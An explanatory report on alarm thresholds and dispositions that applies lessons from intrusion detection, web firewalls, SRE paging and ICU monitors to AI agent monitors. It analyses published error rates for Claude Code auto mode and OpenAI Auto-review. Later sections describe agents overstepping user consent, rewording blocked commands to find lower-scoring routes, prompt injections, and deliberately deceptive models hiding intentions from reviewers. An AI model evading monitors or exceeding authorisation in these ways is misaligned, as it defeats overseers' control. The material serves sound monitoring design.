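An intrusion detection system searches network traffic or system logs for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how low such a system's false alarm rate must be for it to be useful. The example assumes a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about three alarms a day, and two of them are right. If it flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises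 about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are right. Recall, the share of intrusions caught, affects this percentage much less. At the lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still right when the detector catches only 70% of intrusions.

Axelsson concludes that the false positive rate must stay below about 1 in 100,000. Several detectors that researchers had tested by then were 10 to 1,000 times worse. But this requirement depends on what the alarm does. In the example, every alarm goes to one security officer, who probably has other duties and will soon ignore a system that is usually wrong. If the system instead logged suspicious events for people to consult after an incident, 100 useless entries a day would do almost no harm.

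Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection program, lets an administrator choose how it responds to a detection by changing one word in a rule. In Suricata's *Rules Format*, a rule consists of an action, a header with the protocol and addresses, and options that describe the pattern to look for. If the action is "alert", Suricata reports matching traffic. If the action is "drop" and the system can block traffic, Suricata also discards the matching traffic. The rest of the rule stays the same. Suricata's update tool has one configuration file for switching rules off and another for changing their action to "drop", so an administrator can download new rules without losing local decisions about which ones should block.

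The action can also depend on how often a rule matches. Suricata's *Global-Thresholds* gives the example of a rule that raises an alert for every attempt to connect to a server over SSH, a protocol for remote login. A single attempt is hardly suspicious, but if one address triggers the rule about 10 times within a minute, Suricata drops its attempts for the next five minutes. An AI system could respond the same way to a session with many middling scores, even if no single score would justify a block.

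Changing the action can affect what the detector sees later. According to *doc/userguide*, a ticket from OISF, the foundation that maintains Suricata, a drop logs all the alerts for the current packet and then discards the rest of the flow (the connection the packet belongs to). An alert doesn't end the inspection, so changing one rule from "alert" to "drop" may reduce the alerts from other rules, because the traffic that would have triggered them never arrives.

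### Scores and thresholds in web firewalls

A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and rejects those that look like attacks. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free set of rules for such firewalls. The CRS project's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that a rule that matches a request adds 2 to 5 points to a running total, depending on how serious the match is, but doesn't block the request. After all the rules for requests have run, a separate rule blocks the request if the total has reached a threshold (5 by default). The server's response gets its own score, with a default threshold of 4.

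One critical match is therefore enough to block a request. An operator who gets too many wrong blocks might raise the threshold to 10. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles database commands into a request, so an SQL injection can easily score 15 or 20 and still be blocked. A rare attack covered by only one rule normally scores no more than 5, so the firewall would miss it. Because the total depends on how many rules the project has written for each kind of attack, two requests with the same score aren't necessarily equally likely to be attacks. An AI monitor that added up points from separate checks would have the same problem. Its developers could fix it by converting the points to a probability separately for each kind of harm.

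The CRS project advises operators to keep the threshold at 5 and to raise it only temporarily. Cloudflare, which runs firewalls for many websites, offers the same rule set with a default threshold of 40. If a critical match adds 5 points, a request needs eight critical matches before Cloudflare acts. The CRS project calls this an improper implementation that lets attacks through. Cloudflare's customers may prefer to have fewer legitimate requests blocked, and choosing between the two defaults would require error rates for both. Two firewalls running the same rules can stop very different shares of attacks, so a customer learns little from the name of the rule set without knowing the threshold.

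CRS also has four "paranoia levels", which determine how many rules run. The rules at level 1 hardly ever raise false alarms, while those at level 4 catch almost every attack but also flag a lot of legitimate traffic. Raising the level changes the detector, and the CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* describes how to do this without disturbing the blocking. A site that blocks at level 1 and wants to move to level 2 can first run the level 2 rules for detection only. These rules log their matches, but their points don't count towards blocking until the operator has dealt with the false alarms. If the site instead raised its threshold until it had found out which new rules misfire, it would meanwhile let through attacks that it now stops.

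Version 4 of the rule set computes separate scores for blocking and detection (CRS project migration guide, 2026). By default it logs every request with a detection score above zero, whereas version 3 reported only blocked requests. Anyone who wants to lower the blocking threshold needs the additional records, because they show which requests scored just below it. Records of blocked requests alone can only show what would happen if the threshold were higher.

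An optional setting called early blocking rejects a request as soon as its headers score enough points. This saves work, but the firewall never inspects the body of a request rejected this way. If the operator later corrects a false alarm in the headers, the same request may then trigger false alarms in the body that nobody knew about.

Cloudflare describes a similar loss in its older rules. When one of them blocks a request, evaluation stops, so the customer can't see which other rules would have matched. Customers had to choose between logging, which kept this information, and blocking, which gave protection. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) announced a system that separates logging from blocking. For customers who opt in, every signature runs on every request and attaches its results to the request before the system acts on it. The customer then writes rules that use those results,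 for example to block requests that match a high-confidence signature and challenge those that match a medium-confidence one.

The separation also saves time. If no blocking rule depends on a detection, Cloudflare can run it after forwarding the request, so the visitor doesn't wait. Once a customer writes such a rule, the detection has to finish before the request goes through. An AI monitor could work the same way, scoring an action after it happens if the score is only logged, and before it happens if the system may block the action.

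Customers can also test a proposed rule on past traffic. Cloudflare advises that signatures with a very low match rate on that traffic are generally safer to use for blocking. A low match rate does limit disruption, because a signature that matched 10 requests in a month would have blocked at most 10 legitimate requests. But to estimate the signature's precision, someone has to examine those requests and determine how many were attacks.

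### Pages, tickets and the cost of waiting

Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* sorts monitoring output by how soon a person has to act. A page interrupts an engineer at once, a ticket can wait for a working day, and nobody reads a log entry until there is a reason to. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in a companion workbook, shows how to choose between pages and tickets using one measurement, the share of requests that fail.

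A service level objective (SLO) is a reliability target. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the error budget is the 0.1% that can fail. A total outage would use it up in 43 minutes. Google judges an alert by its precision, recall, detection time (how long the alert takes to arrive) and reset time (how long it continues after the problem ends).

The simplest rule is to alert whenever at least 0.1% of requests have failed in the last 10 minutes. It has good recall and detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but its precision is low. An engineer could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the reliability target. Google advises against reducing these alerts by waiting until a problem has lasted an hour, because the delay is the same however severe the problem is.

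Google's recommended rules compare the failure rate with several thresholds over different periods. They page someone if the service has used 2% of its monthly budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and open a ticket if it has used 10% in three days. The table applies both approaches to three constant failure rates.

| Requests failing | Fixed one-hour delay | Budget used by then | Google's rules | Budget used by then |
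|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Alert after 1 hour | 140% | Page after 52 seconds | 2% |
| 1% | Alert after 1 hour | 1.4% | Page after 3.6 hours | 5% |
| 0.2% | Alert after 1 hour | 0.3% | Ticket after 36 hours | 10% |

The fixed delay is far too long for a total outage and shorter than it needs to be when errors build up slowly. The alert can also miss a serious problem, because its timer restarts whenever the service recovers. In one of Google's examples, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. An alert with a 10-minute delay never fires, even after three such failures have used 35% of the monthly budget.

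AI agents also do harm at very different speeds. An agent that copies a few confidential records into each report leaves time for a person to look at it the next day, while one that deletes a production database doesn't. Severity alone isn't enough to choose between a page and a ticket, since a slow harm can end up just as bad as a fast one.

Reset time gets less attention in AI monitoring, but it matters when a system acts on a count of flags. Codex's limit is 10 denials within the last 50 reviews, so old denials eventually drop out of the count. With a running total such as Claude Code's, a few wrong denials in the morning still count toward a stop in the afternoon, so long sessions are more likely to end because of accumulated false alarms.

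Google's method works less well for rare events. If a service gets only 10 requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget, and a rule based on failure rates will page someone for it. Harmful agent actions are usually rare too, so a system can't wait for their rate to rise before alerting anyone. One of Google's remedies is to generate artificial requests, which provide more data but can hide a fault that affects only real users. Planted test actions for an AI monitor have the same limitation, since the monitor may catch all of them and still miss the harms agents actually cause.

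### Intensive care and the value of a few seconds

In the 2014 paper *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. About 380,000 of these alarms were audible, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, a precision of about 11%. This figure applies only to the alarms they examined.

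In *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context* (2009), Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow estimated the effect of delaying alarms. Over 200 hours, they recorded 1,214 alarms and classified 23% as effective, 36% as ineffective and 41% as ignored. Because many alarms stopped by themselves within seconds, a 14-second delay would have removed half of the ineffective and ignored alarms, and a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds. If the longer delay removed no effective alarms, nearly half of the remaining alarms would have been effective.

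A 19-second delay matters little when a patient's oxygen is falling slowly, but it matters more when a heart has stopped, so a hospital needs different delays for different alarms. A delay can also cause an alarm to miss short episodes that keep recurring. If a patient's oxygen fell below the limit for 15 seconds every minute, an alarm with a 19-second delay would never sound, just as Google's alert never fired for the service that kept failing and recovering.

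Adding a delay before an alarm changes what the system detects, even though the sensor reports the same readings as before. The system uses the additional readings to decide whether the alarm is genuine, and a problem that persists is stronger evidence than one that disappears. The sensor and the delay together therefore make a new detector with its own ROC curve, so a delay can remove many false alarms while losing few true ones, which a stricter threshold on a single reading often can't do. A team that introduces a delay should measure recall again, along with how late the true alarms arrive.

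Software can hold an AI agent's command while a slower model examines it, whereas hospital staff cannot pause a patient's heart while a monitor collects more evidence. Holding the command delays the agent but prevents the command from causing harm during the wait. The hold has to come before the command runs. Cloudflare is developing a detector that also reads the server's response, so it can distinguish an attack that returned a list of usernames from one that returned an error. The response is much better evidence, but it is available only after the server has processed the request.

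### Assessment and management in breast imaging

BI-RADS is the American College of Radiology's system for reporting mammograms and other breast images. The radiologist assigns each examination to a category that expresses how likely cancer is. In earlier editions, the wording of a category could include advice, such as considering a biopsy. The fifth edition, from 2013, separates the assessment from the recommended management.

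| Assessment | Likelihood of cancer | Usual management |
|---|---|---|
| 2, benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3, probably benign | Up to 2% | Another examination after about six months |
| 4, suspicious | Over 2%, under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5, highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Recording the finding separately from the recommendation helps when the usual management doesn't suit the patient. A simple cyst is benign, but a doctor may still drain it if it hurts. If a single category covered both, the radiologist would have to either call the cyst suspicious or leave out the recommendation. The radiologist can instead record the cyst as benign and recommend draining it, so anyone who later checks how often "benign" findings turned out to be cancer will get an accurate count.

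Categories 4 and 5 usually lead to the same action, a biopsy, but it is still useful to distinguish them. If a biopsy of a category 5 finding shows no cancer, doctors suspect that the needle missed the tumour and usually repeat the biopsy. A benign result for a category 4 finding is much less surprising. For a similar reason, if an AI system blocks every action that scores above 80, it is useful to record whether the score was 82 or 99. If a reviewer then judges the action harmless, there is more reason to check that judgment when the score was 99.

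The boundary between categories 3 and 4 also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Under the rule from the theory section, a biopsy threshold of 2% is right if waiting six months with a cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A hospital that disagrees with that ratio could recommend biopsies at a different probability without changing how its radiologists assess images. However, separate entries on a form don't guarantee independent judgements. A radiologist who wants to spare a patient a biopsy can choose category 3 and adjust the assessment to fit, much as Mistral may have generated probabilities to match its decisions in the experiment by Kudum and colleagues.

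### Suppressing an alert and deleting a detection

When a rule raises too many alerts, people want them to stop, and most alerting tools provide several ways of doing so. They have very different effects. For a Suricata rule that both drops traffic and raises alerts, the options are these:

| Change | Does Suricata still look for the pattern? | Are there alerts? | Does it still drop the traffic? |
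|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the rule | No | No | No |
| Suppress its alerts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limit how often it alerts | Yes | Fewer | Yes, every matching packet |
| Change "drop" to "alert" | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppression leaves the detection in place, so other rules can still use it. For example, one rule can silently mark a server that has received a certain kind of request, and another can raise an alert only if a second kind of request follows. In Suricata's documentation, a suppressed signature is described in one example as one that "will never match", although the definition above it makes clear that a matching rule's other actions still take place.

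Suppressing alerts is risky because a system can keep blocking after the alerts stop. Cisco warns in its troubleshooting guide for Firepower, a firewall product built on the detection program Snort, that the firewall can drop traffic without recording an event in the management console when suppression is configured. The user sees only that a connection fails. Limits on alerts can also mislead. The limit in Suricata's *Thresholding Keywords* applies to alerts but not to drops, so a report that counts alerts may greatly understate how much traffic the system blocked.

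Suppose an AI monitor keeps flagging an agent for deleting temporary files in a test directory. The operator could add a sentence to the monitor's prompt telling it to ignore that directory. But if someone later stored real data there, the monitor would not record suspicious deletions. The new sentence may also change how the monitor judges other deletions. The operator could instead leave the prompt alone and add a rule in code that sends flags from that directory to the log. The monitor's scores would then still be available if the directory's use changed.

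Sometimes it is right to remove the detection itself. If the monitor flags deletions that the organisation's rules plainly permit, its definition of a violation is wrong, and suppressing only the alerts would leave thousands of false scores in the records. CRS operators regularly write exclusions that switch a rule off for a particular page or form field where it should not apply, for instance because users legitimately submit computer code there.

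### How to change a disposition

Together, the practices of these fields form a procedure for changing what an AI system does with its scores. The monitor from the theory section scores 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose it blocks at a threshold of 3 and the team wants to lower the threshold to 2.5.

1. Freeze the detector. The team records the exact version of the model, its prompt and its settings, and changes none of them until it has finished. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so the team should also rescore some stored actions before and after the change. The scores should differ no more than they do between identical runs. The prompt shouldn't mention the threshold or the consequences of a flag.

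2. Store the raw scores. The record needs the score of every action, including those that passed, along with the detector version, the threshold and what the system did. If a review fails or times out, the record should say so and contain no score.

3. Replay the new rule on stored scores. Here, the replay would show 504 additional blocks. If people then examined all of these actions, they would find 19 harmful ones and 485 harmless ones, or about 25 wrong blocks for each right one. The team can decide whether that is acceptable before any user notices a change. It can also compare 2.5 with other thresholds on the same data without running the monitor again.

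4. Run the new rule in log-only mode. The system goes on blocking at 3, but also records what it would have blocked at 2.5. Firewalls have had this function for a long time. In Cisco's *Drop Behavior in an Inline Deployment*, an administrator can switch off dropping and still generate events, which the firewall labels "Would Have Dropped". Replay depends on old traffic, so log-only mode shows whether agents' work has changed since then. It also reveals faults in the new rule's code and any delays that it causes.

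5. Apply the new rule to a small share of traffic. With 5% of sessions under the new threshold, the team should expect about 24 additional wrong blocks in every 100,000 actions and only one additional right one. The trial will therefore quickly reveal how much the change annoys users, but it will take a long time to show any benefit. For evidence on recall, the team has to rely on labelled cases.

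6. Keep a way back. The threshold should be a setting that an operator can restore within minutes, and the team should decide beforehand what would make it do so, such as a certain number of user complaints or wrong blocks. Going back should restore the old disposition but leave the monitor running.

Existing tools don't always meet these conditions. The CRS project's *Sampling Mode* describes a setting that applies the firewall rules to 1% of requests, then 2%, 5% and so on up to 100%. An operator can set it back to 0% if something goes wrong. But requests outside the sample skip the entire rule set, so the firewall neither blocks nor scores them. The operator therefore can't compare the two groups, and returning to 0% switches off all detection. A better design would score every request and apply blocking only to the sample.

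CRS also draws the sample separately for each request. This would be a mistake for agents, which often try again after a denial. If the system enforced a new rule on a randomly chosen 10% of actions, an agent that tried the same action three times would get at least one attempt past the rule 99.9% of the time. The system should instead sample whole sessions or users and treat all of their actions the same way.

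Log-only mode can also be harder to build than it looks. A user requesting such a mode for Suricata's firewall on the OISF tracker points out that setting the default policy to "accept" isn't enough. The default applies only to traffic that no rule matches, so explicit drop rules would still block. Similarly, if a separate deny rule stops a command before an AI monitor scores it, putting the monitor in log-only mode won't let the command through, and the log won't contain a score for it.

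Another way to introduce enforcement is to begin with an extremely high threshold. Christian Folini, who developed this method for CRS, advises operators to turn on blocking from the start, so that the real blocking mechanism is in use, but with a threshold as high as 10,000, which practically no request will reach. They then lower it step by step. With an AI monitor that gives scores from 0 to 100, a team could start at 100 and lower the threshold as it dealt with the false alarms at each level.

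Replacing the detector requires running the old and new versions side by side. The security company netnea offers a plugin that does this for operators moving from version 3 of CRS to version 4. At first, both versions inspect every request but only version 3 can block. The plugin removes only the two version 4 rules that do the blocking, which is possible because CRS keeps them separate from detection. Version 4 has to run first so that it can log its findings before version 3 ends the request. The operator then lets version 4 block on selected pages, and later on a rising share of the remaining requests. In these later stages, one version still protects each request but the other no longer inspects it, so the operator has to finish any direct comparison of their scores in the first stage.

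An emergency can justify letting a new detection block traffic without the usual logging stage first. On 25 August 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) moved four new detections from "Log" to "Block", as is normal. The next day, an emergency release put a new detection for a serious flaw in Next.js, a popular web framework, straight into blocking. If attackers can take over a server with one request, missing an attack may be worse than a few days of wrong blocks. The release notes list each rule's previous and new action separately from comments on the detection, and one entry in the emergency release has the comment "Detection unchanged". A customer who sees a sudden rise in blocks can use such notes to check whether the detector or the action has changed.

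### Where agents differ from faults and heartbeats

A hospital can replay recorded heartbeats under a new alarm rule and accurately count the alarms it would have raised, because changing an alarm limit doesn't change how a heart beats. Similarly, changing a paging policy doesn't affect how a disk fails. But replaying an agent's actions is accurate only up to the first decision that the new rule changes. If the system had blocked that action, the agent would have acted differently from then on.

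Log-only mode has the same weakness because it never blocks an agent's actions, so it can't show how agents react to being blocked. In the example, the 504 additional blocks could become 1,000 if agents reworded and repeated each blocked command, or far fewer if agents became more careful for the rest of the session after one block. Only the trial on a share of sessions can show which happens. The team should compare whole sessions with and without the new rule by how many tasks the agents finish, how often they retry and what they do instead.

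Intrusion detection is a closer parallel to AI monitoring than heart monitoring is, because intruders adapt. Axelsson points out that a company can't keep a commercial product's signatures secret, and that capable attackers will vary their methods to avoid them. In the tests Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the systems faced attacks that were new to them. Axelsson also mentions old advice about burglar alarms, that an intruder should try during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms and less likely to respond. Such an intruder is partly exploiting how the staff respond to alarms, even if the sensor works perfectly.

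Even without bad intentions, an agent trying to finish a task will often respond to a blocked command by looking for another, and may find one that does the same damage with a lower score. It may also come across the policy itself, for instance in a configuration file in the project it is working on. Copies of the same model tend to look in the same places, so a thousand sessions of one agent could all find the same workaround within hours of a change, whereas two patients' hearts fail independently. A trial that went smoothly in 50 sessions is therefore weaker evidence than one that went smoothly with 50 patients, particularly if the sessions involved similar tasks.

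A language model used as a detector is also less stable than a Suricata signature, because its scores can change with its prompt. The signature matches the same traffic whether its action is "alert" or "drop".

Finding out whether an alert was right also takes longer with an AI monitor. A nurse can usually look at the patient, and an engineer can check whether the website is working. But if an agent deletes a branch that someone needs next month, the log-only record will contain a score and a command but won't show that the deletion was a mistake. The team may have to ask the branch's owner, and should also ask about some of the low-scoring deletions.

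## Published figures from deployed AI monitors

Companies that run AI monitors publish miss rates, approval rates, alert counts and incident rates, often side by side. Some of these figures measure how well a monitor separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Others depend mostly on which actions the company sends to the monitor, where it sets the threshold for flagging them, or what its system does after the monitor flags one.

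### The two stages of auto mode

When Anthropic evaluated Claude Code's auto mode, the monitor ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the cautious first stage answers with a one-word "yes" to block an action, the second stage gets the same input with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. The second stage runs only after a "yes", so it can overturn a block but can't add one.

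Besides the agent's explanations, Anthropic withholds tool outputs from both stages, mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a file or web page to hijack an AI system. A separate probe scans those outputs and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attack. When Anthropic tested other inputs, adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching overreaching actions. The monitor missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but without the user's messages it blocked things that the user had plainly asked for.

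The table gives the published error rates, with d′ calculated from the first two columns.

| | False positives (10,000 real tool calls) | Misses (52 real overreaching actions) | d′ | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 | 5.7% |

Fewer false alarms and more misses are what a higher threshold would produce, so the first two columns alone don't show whether the second stage improves detection. The formula for d′ helps:

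first stage: d′ = z(93.4%) − z(8.5%) = 1.51 + 1.37 ≈ 2.9

both stages: d′ = z(83%) − z(0.4%) = 0.95 + 2.65 ≈ 3.6

A detector with a d′ of 2.9 and a threshold set to flag only 0.4% of harmless actions would miss about 41% of harmful ones. Auto mode misses 17%, so the second stage seems to improve discrimination as well as raise the threshold.

This calculation assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless actions have the same spread. If the harmful scores had twice the spread, at the edge of the range Swets usually found, a higher threshold alone would give a miss rate of about 19%. A test on 52 actions can't distinguish that from 17%. But the second stage clearly adds a lot to the first stage's one-word answer. An operator who had only that answer and wanted a false positive rate of 0.4% would have to ignore about 20 of every 21 flags at random, and would catch only about 4% of harmful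 actions. Anthropic could test how much of the gain comes from reasoning by recording the probability the first stage assigns to "yes", which would give a full ROC curve.

The miss rate is also uncertain. Nine misses in 52 cases is 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't match any whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs.

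The false positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but 0.4% of 10,000 calls is only about 40 blocks, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that those calls were harmless. It also doesn't say whether the sample includes file reads and other calls that skip the monitor. If it does, the rate among calls the monitor judges is higher. Precision, the share of blocks that are right, depends on how often checked actions are dangerous, which Anthropic doesn't publish. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be right. If one in 10,000 were, about 2% would be.

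None of these rates apply to actions that bypass the monitor. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, so it covers more than one would expect from the settings files, but the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether.

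### What a wrong block costs

Anthropic calls auto mode's response to a flag "deny-and-continue". The agent receives the denial as if it were the result of its command, along with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block. The session stops only after three denials in a row or 20 in total.

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 checked actions will have two wrong blocks on average. If every block ended the session, only about 13% of harmless sessions of that length would finish. With deny-and-continue, each wrong block usually leads to just one retry. The detector is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from what the system does after a detection.

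If a wrong block does so little harm, Anthropic could consider dropping the second stage. Suppose that one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. The first stage alone would stop one more dangerous action for about every 780 additional wrong blocks. If each retry took ten seconds, that would add about two hours of agents' time, which would be worth it if the action would have deleted a production database. But the first stage alone would produce 20 wrong blocks in about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 for both stages, so long sessions would keep hitting the limit. The limit of 20 is therefore practical only because the second stage removes most of the false alarms.

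These estimates assume that wrong blocks are independent, but they probably cluster. If a company's internal server isn't on the monitor's list of trusted destinations, the monitor may block every attempt to upload to it. The agent could then reach three denials in a row within a minute, which would stop the session instead of just causing a retry.

In the August 2026 version, Claude Code responds to the same limits by going back to manual approvals. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. A person who has just seen a series of denials may pay more attention than those testers did, but Anthropic gives no figures for this situation.

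Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". False alarms alone could explain the figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, even if the agent never does anything dangerous. Someone would have to examine the denied actions to learn whether they were dangerous.

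### Dangerous actions with doubtful consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger. For example, it detected that a command would overwrite the history of a shared repository, but wrongly treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent, although the request didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the monitor treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

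These are detection errors, because whether the user authorised an action is part of what makes it a violation. But the single verdict combines an estimate of how dangerous the action is with an estimate of whether the user agreed to it. If the monitor reported them separately, the operator could have the system let a dangerous action run when the user had clearly requested it, and ask the user when consent was doubtful. Asking would be worthwhile because the user knows whether they agreed, which the monitor can only estimate. Such questions would have to be rare, and Anthropic has not published how often the two estimates differ.

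Delegation creates a similar problem. When an agent starts a subagent, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's session, so every task appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic therefore runs the monitor when the main agent hands over the task, while the monitor can still compare the task with the user's own words and deny the handover.

### Changes to the detector and changes to the rule

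In 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find weaknesses in auto mode. It showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in. Apollo then tested the revised monitor on other attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

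A lower threshold would also have reduced the miss rate, and Anthropic doesn't report false positive rates before and after the change. But on the attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Lowering a threshold can't make a monitor miss something it used to catch, so the new misses suggest that the detector itself changed, though ordinary variation between runs could account for some of them.

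The type of information added also points to a better detector, because no threshold could make up for lacking it. The command "git reset --hard" throws away uncommitted work, so it is harmless if there is none and possibly disastrous if there is a week's worth. The monitor now gets the repository's status before evaluating such a command. It also gets information on whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

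Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted.

Anthropic also introduced "hard denies", which change the disposition. The monitor may no longer approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A mistake about consent can therefore no longer lead the monitor to approve one of these actions. The monitor still has to recognise that an upload contains secrets, and hard denies don't make it better at that. An organisation that adds its own hard denies may see fewer leaks and more complaints even though its detector hasn't changed.

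### Approval rates and recall in Auto-review

The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review judges an agent's requests to leave the sandbox. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the commands and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the reviewer decides only on requests that would otherwise go to the user.

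Trębacz and colleagues published several figures for the version that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Figure | What they counted | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% approval | Real requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | Threshold, and which requests reach the reviewer |
| 99.93% approval | All actions that went ahead, including those inside the sandbox | Size of the sandbox |
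| About 200 times fewer stops | Interruptions for human approval, compared with manual mode | Who reviews, and what happens after a denial |
| 90.3% recall | Synthetic overeager actions that the reviewer denied | Detector and threshold |
| 99.3% recall | Synthetic prompt injections of three serious kinds that the reviewer denied | Detector, threshold and choice of cases |

Trębacz and colleagues present their approval rates as measures of usability. The rates don't measure detection, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99.0%. The approval rate over all 10,000 actions was higher, at 99.93%, mainly because 9,280 of them stayed in the sandbox and didn't need review. The drop in interruptions depends on what Codex does after a denial. All 720 requests would have gone to a person without Auto-review,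 but only 3 did, because Codex found another way after the other 4 denials.

The approval rate can fall without any change in the reviewer. If too many routine requests need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. If a team adjusted the sandbox so that half of the 713 approved requests no longer needed review, the approval rate would fall from 99.0% to about 98.1%, even if the reviewer made the same decisions about the rest.

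The reviewer denied 0.9% of the requests in the March 2026 sample, which consisted of requests that users had approved. If the users were right to approve all of them, 0.9% is the false positive rate. But people often approve commands without reading them carefully, so some of these denials may have been correct. If we take 0.9% as the false positive rate, the 90.3% recall gives a d′ of about 3.7, almost the same as the 3.6 for auto mode. This similarity means little, because OpenAI used synthetic harmful cases and Anthropic used real ones. With Anthropic's synthetic data leaks instead of its 52 real cases, auto mode's d′ is about 4.2. The harmless actions differ too, since Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox.

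The 99.3% recall that Trębacz and colleagues report for prompt injection covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. In a footnote, they report that recall falls to 90.2% if destructive deletions and tampering with data also count. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the cases weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

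If so, many of these "misses" are decisions about what to block, and the reviewer may have recognised the attack. This matters to an operator who wants to know how often attackers try to hijack its agents, because even an injection that deletes one worthless file is evidence that someone planted instructions in a document. If the reviewer gave a separate score for whether an injection had taken place, the system could allow the deletion and still raise an alert about the document. An approval alone may leave no trace of the attack except an ordinary-looking log entry.

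On another benchmark, MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%, but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. Longer runs give the reviewer more chances to be right, including by accident. At a false positive rate of 0.9%, a run with 50 reviewed actions has a 36% chance of at least one wrong denial. Reports of recall for whole runs therefore need to include the share of harmless runs that contain a denial.

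Users can override a denial, but only for one retry of the exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with a note that the user approved it, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow an override. This gives the reviewer better evidence of consent without switching it off. Overrides are also useful data because a denial that the user overrides is probably a false positive.

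Trębacz and colleagues report that, in tests, people and AI attackers managed to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user hadn't authorised. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer sees nothing. The 90.3% recall was measured on synthetic overeager actions, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer performs in either situation.

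### How much the agent contributes

A test of a complete product measures the agent as well as the monitor. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. When Trajectory Labs attacked Claude models with permission checks bypassed, 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. The agents resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch. The result is reassuring for users but provides very little information about the monitor's recall.

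The figures for Codex are more informative about its safeguards, because the agent by itself was easier to hijack. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Part of the reduction may be due to the sandbox, which full access removes. Anthropic paid for the test and notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

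### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Auto-review has to decide before an action runs, while the agent waits. OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to IT Brief UK, in March 2026 a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each interaction, including the agent's commands and reasoning, within 30 minutes after it ended. The monitor assigned a category and severity level, and people examined the suspicious cases.

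Because nobody had to wait for this monitor, it could read almost everything. OpenAI put its coverage at 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with most of the rest on unusual or local setups. In the Auto-review snapshot, the reviewer saw only 7.2% of actions. But the later monitor couldn't stop a harmful command, such as one that deleted a database. It could only lead to responses that still help after the session is over, such as an investigation or a change to the agent's permissions.

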